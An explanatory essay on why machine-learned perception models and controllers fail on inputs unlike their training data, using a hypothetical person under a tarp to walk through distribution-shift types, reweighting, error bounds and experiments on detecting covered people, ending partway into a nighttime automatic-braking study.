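# Why machine-learned controllers fail outside their training distribution: the example of a person under a tarp

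## A person under a tarp: the scenario and the argument

A machine-learned controller is a program that turns sensor readings into actions. Engineers fit it to recorded examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Such programs steer driverless taxis and move robot arms. They tend to work well in situations that resemble the examples, but in other situations they can fail, sometimes badly and without any outward sign of trouble. Researchers describe these as failures outside the training distribution, meaning the probabilities with which different situations appeared in the data the program learned from. The hypothetical case of a person under a tarp illustrates most of the ideas needed to understand such failures.

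Suppose a robot is patrolling a freight yard at night while a driverless car travels along the service road outside. Engineers trained both on many hours of recordings of people standing, walking or sitting in plain view. Now someone is crawling along the ground under a tarp, perhaps to keep off the rain or to stay hidden. The machines' cameras pick up a low, wrinkled, slowly moving shape with no visible face, legs or upright outline.

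The robot is supposed to report people, but it doesn't report the person under the tarp. No alert goes out, no guard comes to look, and the night's log looks the same as it would for an empty yard. Real patrol robots also have to detect something before a human can respond. Gulf News' *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles* describes Dubai Police's DPR2, which sends its alerts to an operations room. In The Straits Times' *Robot security guard reports for duty at KL's bus terminal*, a robot on trial at a Kuala Lumpur bus terminal alerts a person in a control room, and the security company's chairman includes people lying on the ground among the things it can detect. So at least one operator has thought about people who are not upright, but a tarp also hides a person's outline.

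The car's failure is more direct. It treats the shape as debris, or as nothing at all, and drives on.

This scenario is only an illustration. Evidence about actual machines has to come from experiments and from the record of systems in service. Human drivers have had similar accidents. In late July 2026, a maintenance truck operator spraying weeds on a service road near Moses Lake, Washington, noticed a tarp, took it for wind-blown trash and drove over it. The operator felt a bump, heard a cry and found an injured 61-year-old man underneath, according to KPQ's *Transient Injured After Being Run Over By Grant PUD Truck*. Debris from the highway often blows onto that road, the sheriff's office said in KIRO 7's *Man lying under tarp run over by Grant County PUD truck* (2026). SFBay reported that a driver in Brentwood, California, slowed for what looked like a coloured tarp but could not avoid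 it. It was a sleeping bag with a man under it, and the man died at the scene.

The Moses Lake driver's guess was reasonable. If most tarps on that road are trash, "trash" is the best guess for anyone judging only by the tarp's appearance, and a program fitted to recordings of the same road would probably make the same guess. The tarp case therefore doesn't show, by itself, that machines do worse than people.

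### How a network learns, and what a test score promises

Both machines in the scenario rely on neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. Given an image, it might return a probability that the image contains a person. Training starts from more or less random weights and a collection of examples, each of which pairs an input x with the right answer y. For each example a loss function l measures how far the network's output f(x) lies from y. The average over all n examples is the training error:

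R_emp = (1/n) × [ l(f(x₁), y₁) + … + l(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

An optimisation program then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower this average, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times. The procedure accepts any weights that lower the average, and nothing in it refers to bodies or to why running over one is bad.

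A low training error is weak evidence that the network has found a general pattern, because a network with enough weights can fit even arbitrary answers. The *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* compares a network that has only memorised its training data to a student who memorises past exam papers and cannot answer a new question. Engineers therefore hold back part of the data, called the test set, and measure the error on it after training. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

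The error on the test set is an estimate of the expected error, which is the average loss over an endless stream of new examples from the same source and can't be measured directly. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions for the estimate to be valid. The test data must be independent of the model; for example, none of it can have been used in training. The test examples must be drawn independently from one fixed distribution. There must also be enough of them for the average to stabilize.

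The tarp scenario may violate the requirement of one fixed distribution. The patrol robot's test images came from the same recordings as its training images, so if it gets 99% of them right, its makers can expect about 99% on similar footage. If the yard at night supplies images from a different distribution, the test score guarantees nothing about them without an added assumption about how the two distributions relate. *Dive into Deep Learning* says that its whole account of generalisation fails without such an assumption. Its companion chapter, *Environment and Distribution Shift*, describes models that appear to perform very well on test-set accuracy and then fail catastrophically in use when the data suddenly change.

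A test can miss very rare cases even when the distribution does not change. If one image in a million from the original source shows a person under a tarp, and the test set holds 10,000 images, the chance that the set contains no such image is 0.999999 to the power 10,000, or about 99%. A network that gets every tarp image wrong loses only one part in a million of its expected accuracy, too little to notice in the score.

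### Perception models and controllers

A perception model is a learned program that identifies what is in an image or sensor reading, such as a person twelve metres ahead. A controller, also called a policy, outputs actions such as a steering angle or a braking force. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways of getting from sensing to acting. Its imagined delivery drone uses a chain of modules, in which a perception system describes the surroundings, a prediction module forecasts what others will do, a planner chooses a course and low-level controllers drive the propellers. Its imagined household robot arm uses a single network that turns observations into movements, a design engineers call end-to-end.

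The scenario's patrol robot is little more than a perception model connected to an alarm. The car could use either design or something in between, like the system described in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). In that system, one network combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) readings into a list of objects and a set of learned internal codes. A second network, trained on images and language, helps interpret rare scenes. A decoder takes the output of both networks, predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car.

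The distinction matters for finding the fault. A perception model that labels the tarp "debris" is only partly wrong, because there is a tarp, and the label causes no harm until a controller acts on it. A planner that steers round every solid-looking lump would avoid the person even if no part of the system had recognised that someone was there. The planner can also be at fault when the perception model correctly marks an unknown object but the planner rates it flat enough to drive over. This is why Sinha and colleagues want roboticists to judge the competence of the whole system, and to build safeguards that prevent a collision when the system fails to detect a pedestrian.

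An end-to-end controller may have no "person" label to inspect. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives much the same reason for distrusting networks that go straight from pixels to steering. Waymo has a commercial stake in this conclusion. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), the company's vice president of onboard software made the same argument against competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems.

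### The argument in four premises

Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, gives a short version of the general argument. Developers would presumably not have released a system that misbehaved in training, so when it misbehaves in use, the likely cause is some difference between the two settings. Spelled out for the robot and the car, the argument runs:

1. Training and testing check a system's behaviour only on the kinds of situation that the data sampled.
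2. Use will bring other kinds, by chance or by someone's design.
3. The system will not reliably detect that a situation is of another kind.
4. It will act anyway, and some of those actions will do harm.

An example of Plaut's shows the limits of sampling. A robot learns to make coffee on a worktop that holds only mugs and ingredients. In use, a vase stands in the way. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data fit all three answers equally well. Likewise, recordings that contain no one under a tarp fit the rule "drive over tarps" as well as the rule "drive over tarps unless someone is underneath". The main objection is that learned behaviour often carries over to cases outside the sample. In *HABIT* (2026), a study of robots that handle objects near people, controllers trained with varied clothing colours and several human operators performed only modestly worse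 when the clothing and body outlines were unfamiliar.

It seems hard to deny that a system working in public will meet situations its training did not sample. People do crawl across roads. In *Auto-Pedestrian Fatality, Report #2024-00020416*, Ciesco (2024) records that witnesses saw a man crawling across a street in Arlington, Texas, just before a pickup truck struck and killed him. Plaut adds that the world keeps changing, so a system may eventually meet a situation that was not possible when its makers trained it. Other people will create unfamiliar situations on purpose. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* retells how a Marine disguised as a fir tree approached a person-detecting robot. However, makers can deliberately widen the sample. A simulator that Waymo (2026) introduced already generates scenes its cars never recorded, including one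 with a pedestrian dressed as a tyrannosaur.

A system can fail to detect unfamiliar input partly because of how classifiers produce their confidence figures. A typical network divides 100% among the labels its makers gave it. If those are "person", "vehicle" and "background", the network must score the tarp using only these labels, and it may well give "background" 97%. Sinha and colleagues note that classifiers are often confidently wrong on data unlike the training data. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* (2018) explained that someone who glimpses a confusing picture is likely to recognise the confusion and look again, which the object detectors of that time did not do. Engineers can, however, add a separate detector for unfamiliar input. In *Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform*, Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) put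 one on a small wheeled robot, where it achieved an 87.5% success rate for emergency stops.

The last premise rests on the fact that a controller produces an output at every step, whatever its sensors detect. Keeping a moving car's speed and steering unchanged is also an action. So is the patrol robot's silence, because the guards take it to mean that the yard is empty. But a proposed action may not be carried out. *10 AI Lessons* describes a separate onboard safety system that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that risk a collision.

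Plaut acknowledges that the argument does not cover every failure in use. Some faults were already there during training, and developers either missed them because they were rare or found them and judged them acceptable. The tarp failure could be one of these. If the recordings included two people under tarps and the network missed both, then its developers overlooked a rare case, and the night in the yard did not present a new kind of case. Distinguishing a rare case from a new kind of case requires a more precise definition of "kind" than the four premises provide, and Sinha and colleagues observe that the field has no generally agreed definition of what puts data outside the training distribution.

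## What it means for a situation to lie outside the training distribution

The person under the tarp may be a rare case or a new kind of case, depending on how the probabilities in the yard differ from those in the recordings. As before, x is an input, here a camera image, and y is its correct answer, "person" or "no person". The training distribution P(x, y) gives the probability that image x appears with answer y in the recordings. The deployment distribution Q(x, y) gives the same probability for the yard at night. Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, listed six other names that researchers had used for this idea.

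A joint probability splits into two factors, and there are two ways to split it:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y)

P(x) is how often an image occurs, whatever the answer, and P(y|x) is how likely an answer is given the image. P(y) is how common an answer is, and P(x|y) is how likely an image is among all the cases with that answer. The usual types of shift change one factor in a pair, either P(x) and P(y|x) or P(y) and P(x|y), and keep the other fixed. Support mismatch is a harder problem, in which Q's support, the set of cases to which it gives some probability, includes cases outside P's support.

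| Type | What changes | What stays the same | In the freight yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each image occurs | The answer for a given image | More people under tarps, but a boot or a movement always gives them away |
| Label shift | How common each answer is | What each answer looks like | More people than in the recordings, with the same share of them under tarps |
| Concept shift | The answer for a given image | How often each image occurs | As many lumpy tarps as before, but more of them hide a person |
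| Support mismatch | Q gives weight where P gives none | Possibly nothing | People under tarps, when the recordings contain none |

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives an example of covariate shift in which a vision model learns from daytime images and then works at night. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) motivates label shift with an example from medicine, where diseases cause symptoms. In an outbreak, more patients have the disease, but it causes much the same symptoms as before.

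### The same detector with two error rates

Suppose a detector misses 1% of uncovered people and 70% of people under a tarp. In the recordings, 1 person in 1,000 is under a tarp, so the overall miss rate is:

0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 70% ≈ 1.1%

In the yard, where people have a reason to hide, it is 1 person in 5:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 70% = 14.8%

The model and its miss rate for each group are unchanged. Only the mix of people is different. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, calls this subpopulation shift. The overall miss rate of 1.1% was correct, but it didn't reveal the 70% miss rate for covered people because they accounted for only 7 of the 107 misses per 10,000 people. In the yard, they account for 1,400 of 1,480.

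This example's place in the table depends on what the camera can see. If every image of a covered person shows some sign of the person, the right answer for each image is the same in the recordings and in the yard, and the shift is covariate. Suppose instead that a covered person looks exactly like an empty tarp. If the recordings contain 1 covered person and 99 empty tarps for every 1,000 people, a lumpy tarp there has a person under it 1 time in 100. If the yard has 200 covered people and the same 99 empty tarps, the figure is 200 in 299, or about 67%. The best answer for the same image has changed from "no person" to "person", so P(y|x) has changed along with P(x).

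Moreno-Torres and colleagues would classify the example differently again. They reserve "covariate shift" for problems in which the input causes the answer, as when a card user's behaviour determines whether there has been fraud. In the yard, the answer causes the input, because a person's presence produces the image. For such problems they use "concept shift" when P(x|y) changes and P(y) does not. This would apply if people appeared in the yard as often as in the recordings but were more often under tarps. If people also appeared more often, both P(x|y) and P(y) would change, a case they considered impossible to solve in 2012.

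An analyst can't tell from the robot's footage alone which type of shift has occurred. If lumpy tarps are more common than usual one month, the cause might be windy weather or more people hiding. Tasche (2023) explains that many different joint distributions produce the same stream of unlabelled inputs, so an analyst has to assume something about the shift before estimating how common each answer has become.

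### Reweighting the examples

If the recordings contain at least some covered people, engineers can correct for the new mix. The method, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) traces to a paper by Shimodaira from 2000, multiplies the loss on each example by a weight:

w(x, y) = Q(x, y) / P(x, y)

Averaging the weighted loss over the training distribution gives the unweighted average loss over the deployment distribution, because P cancels. In the yard example, a covered person gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.001 = 200 and an uncovered person a weight of about 0.8. Applying these weights to the old test results raises the average loss from 1.1% to 14.8%. Engineers who knew that 1 person in 5 would be under a tarp could have forecast the higher figure without collecting any new labels.

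Engineers usually have to estimate the ratio. According to *Learning under Target Shift* (2026), covariate shift and label shift get so much attention partly because they make the ratio easier to estimate. Under covariate shift, P(y|x) cancels and leaves Q(x)/P(x), which engineers can estimate from images alone. Label shift leaves Q(y)/P(y), which is one number for each possible answer.

Large weights make the estimate unreliable. A test set with 10,000 people contains about ten covered ones, each with a weight of 200. If the detector misses six of the ten instead of seven, the forecast falls from 14.8% to 12.8%, and if it misses eight, the forecast rises to 16.8%. The effective size of this test set is about 246 people by a standard formula, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. *Mandoline* (2021), a study of how to evaluate models under shift, describes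 the extreme case, in which a handful of training examples resemble the deployment data and receive nearly all the weight.

Training can also give more weight to mistakes on covered people, but for large networks this often achieves little. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found that weighting strongly affects a standard network early in training, but that the effect fades. After enough training, most of the weight ratios tested, which ran up to 256 to 1, gave results indistinguishable from no weighting. The yard example needs a ratio of about 250 to 1. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments and found the same. A likely reason is that once a network gets every training example right, counting some of them 200 times changes little.

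Weighting can even make predictions worse. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, predicted whether participants in a British health study smoked, using training and test groups of different ages. Weighting improved the predictions of a simple linear model but worsened those of a more flexible one, because it made the flexible model's estimates noisier and brought no benefit in return.

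Reweighting doesn't work where training data are absent. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart-failure dataset that contains only men. No choice of weights will make its sex distribution match the general population's. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, proved that when deployment includes cases that training lacks, the reweighted error is lower than the true error. Suppose the recordings contain nobody under a tarp. The weighted sum then includes only the four fifths of people in the yard who are not under one, giving 0.8 × 1% = 0.8%. The true figure is still 14.8%, so the corrected forecast is less accurate than the uncorrected 1%.

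Fang and colleagues propose collecting a small labelled sample from deployment. Their method uses the part that resembles the training data to compute weights and adds the rest directly to the training set. In the tarp example, this would require photographing people under tarps.

Missing data also undermine the table of shifts. Chen and Xia (2026) point out in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that P(y|x) has no definite value for inputs that P never produces. If the recordings contain no image like the one in the yard, it is meaningless, in terms of P and Q, to ask whether the right answer for that image has stayed the same since training.

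### A ceiling on the error, and its limits

Engineers without labels from the yard might at least want to know how bad the error could be. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a ceiling for tasks with two possible answers. Take a class H of classifiers, for example all those that one network could become by changing its weights. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of samples, every classifier h in H satisfies:

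ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_P(h) + ½ d_H(P, Q) + 4 √[ (2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′ ] + λ

- ε_Q(h) is the error in deployment, the quantity of interest.
- ε_P(h) is the error on the training distribution, which an ordinary test set estimates.
- d_H(P, Q) is a divergence, estimated from unlabelled images. For any two classifiers in H, count how often they disagree on the recordings and how often on the yard images. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates that any pair produces. Engineers can approximate it by training a classifier to tell yard images from recordings.
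- The square-root term allows for sampling error. It shrinks as m′, the number of unlabelled images from each place, grows. It increases with d, the VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns of answers H can produce.
- λ is the smallest combined error, on P plus on Q, that any single classifier in H achieves.

In the yard example, suppose two classifiers in H disagree about everyone under a tarp and about nobody else. They disagree on 0.1% of people in the recordings and 20% of people in the yard, so half the divergence is 19.9 percentage points. With plenty of images and λ close to zero, the ceiling is about 21%, which is above the actual miss rate of 14.8%.

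The bound limits the error rate in the yard but doesn't predict it, and for a large network it may be useless. With a VC dimension of one million and one million images from each place, the square-root term alone exceeds 20, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Ben-David and colleagues also stress that the bound is relative, because it depends on λ. Calculating λ requires correct answers from the yard, which the engineers don't have. If a tarp hides a person so well that no classifier can do well in both places, λ is large and the bound doesn't guarantee a low error rate in the yard.

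A small divergence alone also doesn't guarantee that a classifier will work in deployment. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) constructed an example on a line. All training inputs lie at odd multiples of a tiny number and have the answer 0, while all deployment inputs lie at even multiples and have the answer 1. The classifiers in H each divide the line at a single point. A single dividing point can barely separate the two sets of inputs, so the divergence is close to zero. Covariate shift also holds, since no input has two different answers. Yet the classifier that does best in training gets nearly every deployment input wrong.

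The general theorem is that, without labelled deployment examples, no learning algorithm is guaranteed to succeed given only covariate shift and a small divergence, or only covariate shift and a small λ. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough, even without assuming covariate shift.

Some engineers try to shrink the divergence by training a network to produce internal features that look alike in training and deployment. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) shows how this can go wrong. Its example is a square divided into quarters, where the correct answer is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. Training data come only from the upper left and lower right quarters, and deployment data come only from the other two. The rules "upper means 1" and "left means 1" both fit the training data perfectly, and each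 uses a feature with the same distribution in training and deployment. In deployment the first rule is always right and the second is always wrong, but there is no way to tell which is which from the available data.

Newer theory deals with inputs outside the training distribution by assuming smoothness. Chen and Xia pair each training case with nearby deployment cases and compare the answers within each pair, so their measure of concept shift is defined even when the supports differ. Their bound requires that the model's output change only gradually as the input changes. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that a learner can extrapolate stably, with errors that shrink at a known rate, for certain classes of smooth functions with very many inputs. These results suit physical quantities that vary gradually, but they seem less suited to the tarp, where two nearly identical images can have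 opposite answers.

### Is every new photograph outside the distribution?

An input can be extremely improbable under the training distribution and still belong to it. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has 256 to the power 10,000 possible versions, and the chance of getting any particular one again is practically zero. If an out-of-distribution input were defined as one that the training distribution would never or almost never produce, every photograph would qualify. Probability density, which measures how thickly a distribution covers the region around an input, doesn't solve this problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) notes that an input from a thinly covered region need not be a sign of shift, because every distribution produces some unusual cases.

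*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a common geometric definition, in which a model interpolates when a new input lies within the convex hull of the training inputs and extrapolates otherwise. An image lies within the hull if some weighted average of the training images reproduces it exactly. If points are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a known theorem shows that it takes about 2^(d/2) / d samples for new points to fall reliably inside the hull. That is about 11 trillion samples for 100 dimensions, and a small photograph has thousands of dimensions.

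Much the same happens with real images. Balestriero and colleagues took the internal features of a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and randomly selected a few of the 512 numbers that describe each image. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images. This dropped to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. They conclude that current models practically always extrapolate, and that extrapolation in this sense poorly predicts failure.

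The argument shows that the convex hull is a poor way to define the edge of the training distribution. It does much less to undermine the idea of distribution shift, because the test images came from the same source as the training images, and a test score is valid for new images from that source wherever they lie relative to the hull. An earlier paper, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), had already noted that learning in many dimensions requires extrapolation even without any shift. The result does show that we can't conclude a network will fail on an image just because no training image looks like it. *Over-parameterization* (2022) accepts that test images lie outside the hull but describes the extent of the extrapolation as "significant yet limited", which suggests that how far outside an image lies may matter more than whether it is outside.

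Other researchers define novelty by meaning. *OODBench* (2026), a test of models that handle both images and text, defines a semantic shift as a case where the correct answers in use belong to categories that were absent from training. Under this definition, a new photograph of a standing guard isn't novel just because its pixels are, since it still shows a person. But the result depends on the list of categories. Someone under a tarp is nothing new if the list contains only "person" and "no person", but would belong to a new category if "person under a cover" were added.

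A definition based on learned features doesn't need such a list. In an online forum discussion, *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, one participant proposed using an autoencoder, a network that compresses each input and then reconstructs it. If a factory robot opens an emergency exit by mistake, the daylight and sky will compress badly, and the robot should shut down. Another participant objected that a new machine on the factory floor might compress well because it resembles the old ones, but still require different behaviour. Similarly, an autoencoder trained on many recordings of empty tarps would easily compress an occupied one. Methods that score unfamiliarity this way have this problem whenever the learned features leave out what matters for the task.

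A third approach is based on the effect on the task. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) counts an image as in-distribution if the model's answer meets human expectations. Engineers can use this definition to decide which outputs to reject, but it makes "models fail outside the distribution" true by definition, so the statement can't explain why they fail. Sinha and colleagues propose judging the competence of the whole robot, which avoids this problem if engineers specify in advance which conditions the robot can handle.

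Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that because of this ambiguity, people may believe they have made progress on unfamiliar data in general when the progress holds only for one kind. Anyone who calls a situation out of distribution therefore needs to state which description of situations they are using. The description should be coarse enough for the recordings to contain many examples of most categories, and fine enough to separate cases that require different actions. For the yard, suitable categories would be "person in the open", "person under a cover" and "empty tarp". A situation lies outside the training distribution, relative to that description, if its category had zero or almost zero probability in training.

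A rare case differs from a new kind of case largely in whether the recordings contain any examples of it. Reweighting is valid in principle if the recordings include two people under tarps, though two examples are too few to be of much use, and it isn't valid if they include none. Counting examples also depends on someone choosing the categories, and people can't count examples of a category they haven't thought of.

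### New objects and familiar objects in new conditions

A detector trained only to label people and vehicles has no correct label for a horse, so the best it can do is flag the input as unfamiliar. It does have the correct label for a person in fog, and should still apply it. Many researchers call the horse a semantic shift and the fog a covariate shift, but the terms vary. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "concept shift" for new categories, although the term usually means that the right answer for a given input has changed. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) counts inputs outside the training support as covariate shift, although Chen and Xia find the comparison of P(y|x) undefined for those inputs.

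The definition of "out of distribution" affects what engineers can expect from their tools. *COOkeD* (2025), which presents a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, counts only new categories as out of distribution. Familiar objects with a changed appearance count as in-distribution, because the classifier should be able to handle them. Under that convention, a person beneath a tarp is a familiar object in new conditions, and a warning system that raises no alarm is working correctly. The tarp, however, is a new object if it was never among the training categories. The yard scene contains both, so it is unclear how to classify it under this convention.

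Learned controllers can fail badly when familiar objects appear in new conditions. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 learned controllers for robot arms on simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. The researchers kept each task's goal but changed the conditions, for instance by moving the camera, placing an obstacle in the way or partly hiding an object. When the changes came partway through a task, success rates fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points. The drop depended heavily on the type of change. One controller, FastWAM, succeeded 97.8% of the time under the original conditions and 90.3% of the time with reworded instructions, but only 5.2% of the time when the researchers altered its camera and image conditions before the task began.

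## Hidden evidence and unfamiliar appearance: experiments with covered and unusually dressed people

A tarp hides the face, limbs and outline that a camera-based detector could use to recognize a person, and it makes whatever remains visible look unlike the training data. Training on images of people under tarps can address the unfamiliar appearance, but it can't recover evidence that the camera never recorded.

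When occupied and empty tarps in the yard look exactly alike on camera, about 67% of them hide a person. The best rule for those images is to report a person every time, which is wrong for the other 33%. That 33% is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any amount of training can achieve with the same camera. If a boot sticks out from under every occupied tarp instead, the Bayes error is zero, and any mistakes the network makes are failures of learning.

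*Seeing Under the Cover* (Liu and Ostadabbas, 2019) states that a covered object is recognisable only if the image taken after covering it still depends on the object's shape and position. This depends on the sensor as well as the cover. If a blanket is stretched tightly over two limbs, a depth camera, which measures distance, gives the same reading wherever a third limb lies beneath it. A thermal camera can still locate the third limb if the limb touches and warms the blanket.

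Experimenters can separate the effect of hidden evidence from that of unfamiliar appearance by keeping the sensor, the people and the covers the same, and changing only whether the training data include covered people. If including them raises the score sharply, the evidence was already in the images.

### Colour photographs of people under blankets

Much of the useful evidence comes from studies of people in bed, because hospitals want to monitor how patients lie. For *Simultaneously-Collected Multimodal Lying Pose Dataset*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) photographed 109 volunteers in 45 poses each. The volunteers held every pose uncovered, under a sheet about 1 mm thick and under a blanket about 3 mm thick. A colour camera, a depth camera, a thermal camera and a pressure mat recorded them simultaneously. Because the volunteers kept still while an experimenter changed the covers, the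 researchers could mark 14 body joints on the uncovered picture and reuse the marks for the covered ones. The dataset, known as SLP, therefore includes correct joint positions even for pictures in which the covers hide the joints.

*BlanketGen2-Fit3D* (Karácsony, Carmona and Cunha, 2025) used the colour photographs from SLP to test a network that locates joints. The network had already learned from large collections of general photographs, which may have included some blankets. Part of that training was reconstructing pictures with 75% of their patches blanked out, which should help with hidden body parts. The researchers then retrained its final layers on Fit3D, a set of videos of people exercising indoors.

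They trained one version of the network on only the original videos, and another on those videos plus over 1.2 million frames with simulated blankets, which a physics program had draped over a three-dimensional model of each person's body. The score is the percentage of joints that the network locates with an error of at most 5% of the size of a box drawn around the person, or about 9 cm for a box 1.8 metres long.

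| Test images | Original videos only | With simulated blankets added |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise videos, no blanket | 98.3% | 98.4% |
| Exercise videos, simulated blankets | 93.3% | 97.7% |
| People in bed, uncovered | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| People in bed, real blankets | 31.3% | 33.6% |

Real covers lowered the first version's score by about 50 percentage points, and its average error on covered people was larger than the distance from head to chest. Training with simulated blankets recovered most of the loss on simulated blankets but only 2.3 points on real ones. When the researchers retrained the whole network instead of just its final layers, the version trained with simulated blankets reached 99.0% on simulated blankets but fell to 26.5% on real ones. They suspect that the retraining had begun to erase what the network learned from the more varied general photographs.

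Some of the loss on the bed photographs comes from differences between the two datasets other than blankets. They mark certain joints in different places; the hips, for example, are lower in SLP. The people in Fit3D also mostly stand, and about 98% of the simulated-blanket frames come from standing exercises. But both differences already affect the 81.0% score for uncovered people in bed, so they can't easily explain the fall to 31.3%.

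Karácsony and colleagues argue that SLP is harder than real monitoring because its blankets were laid over people who were keeping still, and so had fewer wrinkles than blankets that have moved with a sleeper. The covers also had no pattern to show how the cloth bends, and some of the photographs were out of focus or badly exposed.

The gain on real blankets may be small because the simulated blankets look too little like real ones, or because a plain, still blanket leaves too little evidence in a colour photograph. Liu and colleagues provide some support for the second explanation. They found that human annotators could hardly recognise poses from colour images taken in darkness or under heavy covers, and they left colour images out of their own evaluation. However, Liu and Ostadabbas point to covered colour photographs in which the pose is still apparent, and a network might also use cues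 that people overlook. The direct test would be to train the colour network on some of the real blanket photographs and test it on people who were not in the training photographs. Karácsony and colleagues used SLP only for testing, and suggest training on it as future work.

### The same covers through a thermal camera

Thermal cameras make it easier to separate the effects of hidden evidence from those of unfamiliar appearance. A blanket blocks the long-wave infrared radiation that a warm body gives off, but a body touching the blanket heats it. Liu and Ostadabbas simulated a limb as a cylinder under a thin cover and found that the cover was warmest where the two touched. The location of the warm patch therefore depends on where the limb is, even in complete darkness.

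A network trained on thermal images of 90 people and tested on 12 others placed 98.0% of joints correctly, meaning within 20% of the person's torso length from the true position. It scored 96.0% in a simulated hospital room with new volunteers, a different bed and newly bought covers. However, the training images included all three cover conditions. The experiment shows that thermal images contain enough evidence to locate covered people, but it doesn't show how well a network would locate them if its training images included no blankets.

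In *Towards Accurate Cross-Domain In-Bed Human Pose Estimation*, Afham, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2021) trained a network on thermal images of 30 uncovered people and tested it on covered people. It placed only 39.5% of joints correctly, meaning within half a head's length of their true positions. Liu and colleagues had reached 94.0% by the same measure with the same type of network, trained on labelled images with and without covers. For a second type of network the gap was larger, 24.1% against 92.5%. The same kind of sensor had thus recorded enough to find nearly all the joints, so most of the failure on covered people came from their unfamiliar appearance.

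Afham and colleagues then recovered much of the loss without labelling a single covered image:

1. They trained a program to redraw thermal images of uncovered people as if a sheet or blanket lay on top, using unlabelled images of other people under real covers as a guide. The joints stay in the same place when the cover appears, so the old labels still apply. Training on the redrawn images raised the score from 39.5% to 72.4%.
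2. They darkened and blurred parts of the redrawn images to imitate heavier covers, which brought the score to 73.4%.
3. They made a copy of the resulting network and trained it to match the original's predictions on real covered images. The copy reached 76.1%.

This gain is far larger than the one Karácsony and colleagues got from simulated blankets. One likely reason is that the redrawing program learned from images of real covers in the same dataset as the test images. Another is that the thermal images contained more evidence to begin with.

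The gap between 39.5% and 94.0% is only a rough measure of the effect of unfamiliarity, because the higher-scoring network was trained on three times as many people and its test also included uncovered people. *In-Bed Pose Estimation* (Yazıcı, Colantonio and Ekenel, 2024) warns that papers in this field test on different portions of the data, so their scores are not fairly comparable.

In *In-Bed Human Pose Estimation from Unseen and Privacy-Preserving Image Domains* (2021), Cao, Armin and colleagues included covers in the training data and used thermal and colour images together. They scored 96.5% on uncovered people and 92.5% on covered people. In the hospital room, the figures were 95.8% and 93.7%. Lost evidence therefore seems to have lowered the score by two to four points, compared with roughly fifty for unfamiliarity.

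A patrol robot with a thermal camera could benefit in the same way, but a tarp in a freight yard is a harder case than a blanket on a bed. Liu and Ostadabbas waited 10 to 20 seconds after each change of cover, whereas a person crawling under a tarp keeps changing where it touches them. Leftover heat can also mislead. Volunteers who moved left warm traces of their previous pose on the bed, and the researchers had to use a cooling mat to make the traces fade faster. The most important difference is that every image in SLP contains a person, so the bed networks had to locate joints but did not have to decide whether anyone was there, which the robot must do.

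### Reflective clothing and automatic brakes

Clothing can make a person look unfamiliar without covering any more of the body. Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested this in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation. They drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin on a crossing at night and recorded whether the automatic brakes responded. The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Human drivers quickly recognise a person from the way such strips move. Light towers were either off or provided 10 lux or the federally recommended 20 lux.

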